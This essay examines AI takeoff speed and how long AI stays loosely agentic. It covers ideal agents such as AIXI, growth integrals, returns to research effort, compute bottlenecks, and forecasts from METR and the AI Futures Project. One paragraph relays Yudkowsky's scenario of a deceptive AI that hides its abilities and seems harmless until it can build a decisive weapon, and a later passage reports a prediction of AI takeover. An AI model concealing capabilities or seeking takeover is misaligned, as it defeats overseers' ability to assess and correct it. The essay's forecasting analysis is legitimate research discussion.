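# Takeoff speed and how long AI stays far from the ideal agent

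## Takeoff speed, ideal agents and the argument that joins them

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from being roughly as useful as a human worker to being far beyond that. People already disagreed about it in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual change over decades or centuries and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected one that took between a few hours and a few years, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Takeoff speed matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People could learn from a long run of imperfect systems if the change took decades, but would have to rely on whatever they had worked out beforehand if it took days.

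Alignment research includes both agent foundations and empirical work. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual, and much of it is about idealized agents, which have consistent beliefs and goals and always choose the best available action. Empirical work consists of experiments on current AI systems, which are very capable but do not obviously resemble these ideal agents. How much effort each deserves depends partly on how long AI will keep resembling today's systems, and a familiar argument links that to takeoff speed.

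### The ideal-agent limit

The usual account of an ideal agent comes from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to one's ends. The agent gives every possible outcome *o* a number for how good it is, its utility *u(o)*, and gives each outcome a probability under each option *X*. The expected utility of an option is the sum

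$$EU(X) = \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o)$$

and the agent prefers whichever option has the larger sum. An even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent takes it over a sure outcome worth 4.

An agent's preferences will fit the formula if they satisfy four axioms, even if the agent never does this arithmetic. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change how the agent ranks them. Continuity requires, roughly, that any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset if it is made unlikely enough.

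Much of the case for these axioms rests on money pumps. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with one set in 1955. An academic holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A, because the pay gap between those two is large. The dean hints that a small payment might change the offer. The academic pays $20 to swap A for C, then $20 to swap C for B, and then $20 to swap B for A. Each trade was an improvement by the academic's own preferences, but together they leave the academic with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

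Gustafsson grants that an academic who foresaw the whole sequence would avoid the loss. Anyone holding B would pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. The academic prefers C to that, so they take C and stop. Gustafsson therefore puts the payment first. The academic starts with A, and the opening offer is to pay a small sum, keep A and hear no more offers. Refusing it brings an offer to swap A for B, and refusing that brings a last offer to swap A for C. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would choose C over A. The middle offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and they would choose B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and paying a little to keep A, and they choose to pay. Foresight thus leads the academic to pay for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

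Gustafsson finds compelling money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and an argument that is almost a money pump for Continuity. Other philosophers are not convinced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four standing challenges to expected utility theory: infinite value, goods that people cannot weigh on one scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. What money pumps can establish about machines is also limited, because they are arguments about which preferences are rational. A machine with circular preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right trades.

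Expected utility theory does not settle where the agent's probabilities come from. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, closed that gap by assuming unlimited computation. His agent, AIXI, works in cycles. In each cycle it sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. If AIXI knew how its environment worked, this would be ordinary expected utility maximization with reward as the utility. Since it does not know, it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for its action at step *k*, with *m* the last step, as

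$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that produces the observations and rewards in question when a universal computer *U* runs it on AIXI's actions. A program *ℓ(q)* bits long gets the weight 2 to the power −*ℓ(q)*, so every extra bit halves its weight, and simpler explanations of the past count for more. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. At every step until the end, the sums average over what the environment might do next, and the maxima pick the best action.

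Hutter argues that AIXI is the "most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but it is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. He constructed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which is limited to programs up to length *l* that run within time *t*, but its computation time grows as *t* · 2^*l*. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^*l* is around 10^30.

AIXI differs from a real machine in more than computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as an intended gold standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). It also describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, because AIXI acts on its environment from outside and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. Any actual agent is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant, then at the Machine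 Intelligence Research Institute, point out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and cannot store one accurate, detailed model of it, let alone all possible ones.

One of their examples illustrates the kind of problem agent foundations studies. An agent must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and has access to its own source code. Its program searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets it prove that taking the $10 would yield nothing. This conclusion is true but useless, since the agent does not take the $10, and in logic any statement that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is then automatically true. AIXI avoids this problem because its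 formula treats its own action as a variable that can be set freely from outside.

The ideal-agent limit is a theoretical endpoint at which a system has consistent beliefs and preferences and chooses the best available action according to them. AIXI is its most extreme form. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) puts Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. No physical machine reaches this limit, so what matters is how close a system comes.

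### Loosely agentic systems

A language model produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers run it in a loop where it can issue commands, read the results and choose the next step. Such agents now do large pieces of work. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that translated the code of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. It translated about 500,000 lines in under two weeks.

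AIXI chooses every action, from the first cycle to the last, to maximize a single sum of rewards. People gave the system that translated Bun its aim, and success meant that the new program did what the old one did. The work required planning and error correction that would occupy a team of engineers for a long time, but the model did not need to have a goal of its own, keep that goal the next week on an unrelated job, or rank the outcomes of its choices on one consistent scale. A system is loosely agentic if it can do demanding tasks like this one without pursuing stable, consistent goals across situations and over time.

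Whether present language-model agents fit that description has to be measured. The translation of Bun is good evidence of their skill but poor evidence for or against their having stable goals, because a system with perfectly stable goals could have done the same work. If they do fit it, there is an intermediate period in which AI is capable enough to change the world but still far from the ideal-agent limit. Takeoff speed matters to the argument because it is supposed to measure how long this period lasts.

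### Three ways to measure a takeoff

Timelines are forecasts of when a takeoff begins, and they are easy to confuse with forecasts of its speed. Someone may expect human-level AI within two years followed by several decades of slow change, or nothing for thirty years and then a transformation within a month. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she suspects many people who are not very worried about AI expect AGI very soon but expect AI to transform the physical world only much later. She adds that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later start, and that people who predict the earliest dates often have a milder sort of "AGI" in mind, so they date the start of takeoff earlier and make it look longer than it is.

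The classic definition of takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The definition is attractive because it is about capability itself, but both endpoints are vague. As Cotra says, it is hard to state how "super" an intelligence must be without naming what it could accomplish in the world.

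Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic test: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano is therefore predicting several years of unmistakable economic upheaval before the most extreme phase. A takeoff that passed through his stages in a few years would still count as moderate, not slow, on Bostrom's scale. People also tend to use "slow" to mean smooth, though a smooth takeoff can be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually from one millimetre to the next but is very steep overall.

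Cotra proposes measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace over the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at that pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists in 2028. On the view she labels fast, AI first improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly moves. Then it produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, there is still a feedback loop, but it depends on machines first automating all the physical work of making AI, and the world becomes unrecognizable within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to keep up its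 old pace, and so expect no takeoff at all.

These measures can give different results for the same future. In Cotra's fast scenario, takeoff by Bostrom's measure might end after a few months, when superintelligence exists, but Cotra's own measure would show almost no change by then.

### Why output can lag behind capability

The same problem affects Christiano's test more severely, because world output is the sum of everything people and machines produce, and AI starts as a tiny part of it. The table below uses invented figures in which AI's output grows at a steady rate of fivefold a year and the rest of the economy does not grow.

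| Year | AI output | Rest of economy | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 100 | 100.08 | |
| 1 | 0.4 | 100 | 100.4 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 102 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 8% |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 36% |
| 5 | 250 | 100 | 350 | 133% |

World output grows by half in the first four years and then more than doubles in the fifth. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a steady rate throughout. If AI output tripled each year instead, the case would fall almost exactly on his boundary between slow and fast takeoff. The calculation also assumes that AI output is added to human output. If machines also make human workers more productive, growth appears earlier and the takeoff looks slower.

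Astral Codex Ten sets out Yudkowsky's further reasons to distrust economic output as a signal. Regulation can keep useful but imperfect AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without regulatory approval. A deceptive AI might also hide its abilities. Suppose its effective IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan may be to seem harmless for a year, during which economic growth would look disappointing. Steady progress also need not affect society at a steady rate. If a system's IQ triples every year, going from 5 to 15 yields a minor paper about a benchmark, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

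All of this is compatible with gradual growth in capability, but it bears on whether anyone watching the economy would notice that growth. Yudkowsky also denies that capability will grow smoothly. He points to the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in brain size brought language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas AI companies are looking for usefulness and will adopt each improvement as it becomes available. That seems a good reply to the analogy, but it does less to defend the test based on economic output, because a company can have a very capable system well before the system has much effect on the world economy.

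### From takeoff speed to research priorities

According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff lets people test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board, so they don't have to get everything right in advance. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI arrives while most people still believe it is decades away, and alignment theory has to be ready by then without any trial and error. Astral Codex Ten draws a lesson mostly about policy, which is that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on the capacity to steer governments and companies. The argument about research applies the same premises to the choice between theory and experiment.

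The argument is that takeoff speed determines the length of the intermediate period, when AI is only loosely agentic. That length, together with what happens during the period, determines how important the period is, and so the relative value of agent foundations and empirical alignment work. With a fast takeoff, AI is loosely agentic only briefly, and little of consequence happens before it comes close to the ideal. The decisive systems, those whose behaviour settles whether the transition goes well, are then near-ideal agents, which theory describes better than experiments on today's models do. With a slow takeoff, loosely agentic systems are around for years and may be the decisive ones, in which case experimenters are already studying roughly the right kind of system.

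Each step of the argument can fail. The step from speed to length assumes that systems become more agentic as they become more capable, and at a similar pace. But capability could grow quickly in systems that remain loosely agentic, or strongly agentic systems could appear while capability is still growing slowly. The step from length to importance could fail because an irreversible decision might be made within a few months, or not made in a decade. Even if everyone agreed about the period, the value of the research would depend on other things too. Experiments on current models are worth less if their findings do not carry over to later, more agentic systems; theory is worth little if nobody can finish it before those systems arrive; and either is a poor use of an extra researcher if other people will do it anyway.

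## How takeoff speed sets the length of the intermediate period

To turn a takeoff speed into a number of years, one has to know where capability starts, where it has to end up, and how fast it grows at every level on the way. Let *A* stand for some measure of an AI system's capability, and *f(A)* for how fast capability grows once it has reached the level *A*, in units per year. A small gain *dA* then takes *dA/f(A)* years. The time between two levels is the sum of these small stretches, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out:

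$$T = \int_{A_0}^{A_1}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If *A₀* is the level at which AI becomes capable enough to change the world, and *A₁* is the level at which it comes close to the ideal-agent limit, then *T* is the length of the intermediate period. The slower growth is at a given level, the more that level adds to *T*.

Economists usually assume that *f(A)* = *kA^q*. The constant *k* sets the pace at the start, and the growth exponent *q* sets how the pace changes as capability rises. If *q* is 0, capability grows in a straight line. If *q* is 1, it grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. If *q* is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. With this assumption the integral has a simple solution:

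$$T = \frac{A_1^{\,1-q}-A_0^{\,1-q}}{k(1-q)}\ \text{ if } q\neq 1, \qquad T=\frac{\ln(A_1/A_0)}{k}\ \text{ if } q=1$$

The following example uses invented numbers. Capability has to rise from 1 to 64, which is six doublings. The cases differ only in the exponent. In each one, capability starts growing at a rate that would double it in six months if the rate stayed constant, so *k* is about 1.39 per year.

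| Rise in capability | Months at *q* = 0.5 | Months at *q* = 1 | Months at *q* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 7.2 | 6 | 5.1 |
| 2 to 4 | 10.1 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 4 to 8 | 14.3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 20.3 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 16 to 32 | 28.7 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 32 to 64 | 40.6 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Whole period | 10.1 years | 3.0 years | 1.26 years |

The period lasts ten years, three years or fifteen months, even though the initial growth rate is the same in each case. The exponent also affects which systems people get to observe. At *q* = 1.5, the first three doublings take about 74% of the time, so anyone running experiments would spend most of the takeoff on systems with at most an eighth of the final capability and have about four months for everything above that. At *q* = 0.5, the first three doublings take only 26% of the time, leaving most of the takeoff for observing more advanced systems.

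The end point of the period also matters much less if growth is fast. If AI has to reach 6,400 instead of 64 before it is close to an ideal agent, the period lengthens by about two months at *q* = 1.5, a little over three years at *q* = 1, and more than a century at *q* = 0.5. Someone who expects growth to be faster than exponential can therefore be fairly confident that the period will be short, even if they are very unsure how capable a near-ideal agent would have to be. If they expect slower growth, they need to know the end point before they can say anything useful about the length.

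### Generation time

When *q* is above 1, capability in the formula also reaches infinity on a definite date, about 17 months after the start in the example. Ord traces this to the assumption that every gain immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, AI speeds up AI research in rounds. A model helps researchers find a better way of training, and they use it to train a new model, which contributes nothing until it is ready. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

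If a generation takes four months, the ten-year period in the example has room for about 30 generations, the three-year period for 9, and the fifteen-month period for only 3. The fifteen-month period therefore offers very few chances to check whether a safety method that worked on one system still works on its successor.

Even the count of 3 is not quite coherent, because its formula assumes that growth compounds continuously. Suppose instead that each four-month generation adds an amount proportional to *A*^1.5, with the proportion set so that plain exponential growth would still double capability every six months. Capability then goes from 1 to 1.6, 2.8, 5.5, 13, 40 and 191. It passes 64 in the sixth generation, so the period lasts two years instead of fifteen months. But the last step goes from 40 to 191, so nobody can study a system in between. Ord similarly worries that larger jumps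 per release in self-improving AI would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of AIs of intermediate power.

Ord proves that when AI improves in rounds, its capability can become infinite in finite time only if it grows without limit over successive rounds and the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. If every round takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so capability stays finite however large the finite gain from each round.

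Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if they shorten fast enough. Rounds lasting half a year, a quarter of a year, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year. Rounds lasting one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any limit. Ord's example of a process that shrinks fast enough comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of computers in two years. These AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings are over within four years.

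Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The result matters because it draws attention to how short a generation can get. He thinks it very unlikely that generations can become arbitrarily short. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of its research ability, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

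Ord finds it plausible that growth would then go through several phases. It begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, and finally it levels off. If that is right, *q* is above 1 for only part of the way, and using a single value of *q* in the integral for the whole intermediate period will give the wrong length. This should not be very reassuring. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring a decade of progress every year.

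### Returns to research effort

Economists have tried to estimate whether progress would accelerate once AI does all the work of AI research. They usually report the returns to research effort, *r*. This is easy to confuse with the growth exponent *q*, especially since Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, derive *r* from the equation

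$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The number *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and *λ* measures how much extra labour adds. When AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, because the same computers can run more AI researchers or better ones. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and the right-hand side becomes a constant times *A* to the power 1 + *λ* − *β*. So

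$$q = 1+\lambda-\beta, \qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Both *q* and *r* pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. Only *q* can be used in the integral, because *r* does not determine how strongly progress accelerates.

Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, which gives a *q* of 1.39. (The corresponding *r* is also 1.39, but only because *β* is so close to 1.) Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.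 This projection holds only if *r* stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

The estimate of *λ* is a reason for caution. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce about 2.6 times as much progress. In the theory behind these models, as Ord describes it, *λ* is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If *λ* were 1, *q* would be about 1.28 even if *r* were still 1.39, and by the same arithmetic the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months instead of 17.

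*r* itself is also very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three the data are compatible with progress that slows down after full automation. Chan and colleagues say the true value might be lower than the estimates because the data come from years in which companies were also using far more computing power (compute), and some improvements that look like better ideas may have worked only because the computers were bigger. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which suggests the true value is higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who publish in a field, which could bias the result either way.

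The time it takes to train a new model makes the 17-month figure harder to believe. In that calculation, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. They suggest that companies might keep improving one model after its main training, or find ways to train new ones much faster, but say it is unclear how far either approach can go. If neither goes far enough, most of the later doublings will have to wait for a training run to finish.

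### Computing power as a bottleneck

The calculation also leaves out AI researchers' need for compute to run experiments. If a company had a million more researchers and no more computers, its progress would depend on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, compute limits research output no matter how many researchers there are.

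*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for growth. With an elasticity above 1, the exponent is 1 + *λ* − *β*, as before. With an elasticity below 1, research effort eventually reaches its ceiling, *λ* drops out, and the exponent falls to 1 − *β*. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

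With *β* at 1.01, the exponent falls to about zero and growth is roughly linear. In the invented example, capability would take about 45 years to go from 1 to 64 if such a ceiling applied from the start. The real delay would be shorter, because companies would buy more computers in that time. But its length would then depend on how fast people can build chip factories and data centres rather than on how clever the AI researchers are.

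Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute, and they measured how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee. They found an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold. Their second model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments get more expensive as the models grow. With this model, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Economic theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

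Neither result deserves much weight. The dataset has 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they say that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The most helpful evidence would show whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. If they do, researchers can avoid much of the bottleneck, because a company can run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size with the compute needed for one large one. Chan and colleagues also regard the question as open.

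A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Human-written text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI can already learn from its own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but learning biology may require slow experiments in the real world. Some research tasks may also resist automation and hold up all the others. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this bottleneck, but there are no data on which tasks would be hard to automate or how much delay they would cause.

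### Whether progress has begun to speed itself up

All of these models describe what happens after AI has taken over AI research. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), studied when the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI keeps accelerating AI progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs don't grow. According to Chan and colleagues, who rely on that analysis, the gains from automation have not reached this threshold, though newer systems are probably getting close to it.

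On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. METR found no bottleneck or diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration.

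Outsiders cannot check how well founded this is. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for the length of the takeoff. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

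A twofold speed-up is also compatible with very different futures. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, the change would be in *k*, and the three-year period in the example would last eighteen months. To show that *q* is above 1, METR would need evidence that the pace keeps rising as capability does. Even that would not be conclusive, because Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range don't establish what happens beyond it. For example, capability would never become infinite if monthly growth kept rising in the pattern 10%, 20%, 30%, even though such growth looks explosive.

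Other evidence points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looks at the length of the real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than one would expect from METR's benchmark results on task length. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. His objection also applies to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which rests on scores on well-specified tests. But the two findings may not conflict, because they concern different companies, and an AI could speed up research a good deal by doing many short tasks quickly, even if it rarely finished a long one.

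### Forecasts in years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines estimates of this kind in a model that predicts when AI will reach certain milestones. One milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than go without AI for coding. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of how governments might pace AI development, reports the group's estimate that getting from the first milestone to the second would take 1.5 years at full speed.

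Gan builds a scenario around that figure in which AI covers the upper half of the distance in the last 3 of the 18 months. This resembles the *q* = 1.5 case above, where the weaker systems also took up most of the time. But the scenario is not independent evidence for the pattern, because the late speedup depends on Gan's assumptions that the final AI does research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder with the same compute, and that compute doubles every six months.

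In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to account for generation time. The model had treated software improvements as immediate, and it now simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from them. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, adjusted his own forecast further in both directions. He capped the length of some simulated takeoffs because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum length of six months, to allow for sequential steps the model may have missed.

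AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates far more visibly than its estimate of how long takeoff will last. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so takeoff was forecast to begin earlier but not to be much shorter. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if developers do not deliberately slow down. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

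A change in the pace of AI progress can alter how long the takeoff lasts as well as when it happens. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, they calculated, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, more than a year and a half. They later raised the 65% to about 75%, and the November update puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Within nine months, the same forecasters had reason to expect a longer takeoff than they first wrote and reason to doubt that it would be longer.

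Forecasts are hard to compare because they start and end at different points. In 2023 Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He gave about a 10% chance that it would take less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten years. His median of three years is twice the AI Futures Project's 1.5 years, but his forecast also starts with less capable AI. The AI Futures Project starts with AI that can do all the coding at an AI company, which is probably well past 20%.

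The intermediate period has arguably begun already, since AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, according to a company figure that Chan and colleagues cite. It would end when AI comes close to an ideal agent, which could be before or after AI overtakes the best human experts, so the period does not match either stretch. Including the time before the Automated Coder makes it longer than 1.5 years, unless AI becomes strongly agentic early. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict a 1.5-year takeoff and still be badly wrong about the length of the intermediate period.

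### Smooth growth or a sudden jump

A forecast of the whole takeoff also leaves open whether growth is smooth along the way, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. Yudkowsky expected *f(A)* to suddenly become enormous at some level, as he thought had happened between chimpanzees and humans. On this view, AI might take decades to reach that level and then pass through everything above it in almost no time. Christiano expected *f(A)* to rise steadily, because he thought an AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before one that is great at it.

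The invented example shows that takeoff can be very fast even if Christiano is right. At *q* = 1.5 the growth rate never jumps, but the last three doublings together take only about four months. When capability rises in four-month steps, the same smooth rule produces a system at 40 followed by one at 191. To people who see only the finished models, this would look very much like the jump Yudkowsky predicted.

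METR's finding fits Christiano's picture fairly well, since AI seems to be speeding up research considerably while people still do much of the work. The finding does not rule out a jump later. Christiano's view also does not mean that people have plenty of time. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

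### What the capability measure leaves out

The integral is only as informative as *A*, which in most of these models measures something other than intelligence. Often it measures efficiency, such as how much compute a company needs to run an AI that can do a human researcher's job. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many of these AIs, but none of them is any smarter. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done. He regards the efficiency models as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues would like *A* to cover both efficiency and intelligence, but are unsure how to weigh them against each other.

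Some measures could rise without limit while important abilities stayed poor. Ord suggests that a system with unlimited compute might solve any problem whose answer a computer can check, yet still fall short where there is no clear way to score the result. Similarly, if METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can do went to infinity, the AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

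The value of *q* also depends on the scale people choose. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating for chess players. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by playing strength itself. Changing the scale does not change the time between two particular systems, because *A* and *f(A)* change together and the integral stays the same. But *q* and the end point must be on the same scale. For instance, the published values of *r* come from training efficiency, so they cannot be combined with a guess about how intelligent a near-ideal agent would be.

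The intermediate period ends when AI reaches a certain degree of agency, and nobody has worked out where that degree falls on any of these scales. AIXI would be an ideal agent if it had unlimited computation, because its formula specifies how to use that computation to pursue a single goal. A language model has no such formula. With enough research, it might do the same work it does now with a millionth of the computation and still have no stable goals of its own, in which case the intermediate period would not have ended.

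## Whether AI becomes more agent-like as it becomes more capable

The formula for the length of the intermediate period requires an end point measured in capability, so it works only if agency changes with capability in a known way.

Buck Shlegeris's 2022 post *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* describes a slow takeoff as one in which AI is already a very big deal before AGI arrives. By then, many alignment problems will have shown up in weaker systems, and companies will be working on them for their own reasons. A reader replied that an important part of the question is how fast "agency takeoff" is, as opposed to takeoff in economic output or power, and described two slow takeoffs that are otherwise very different.

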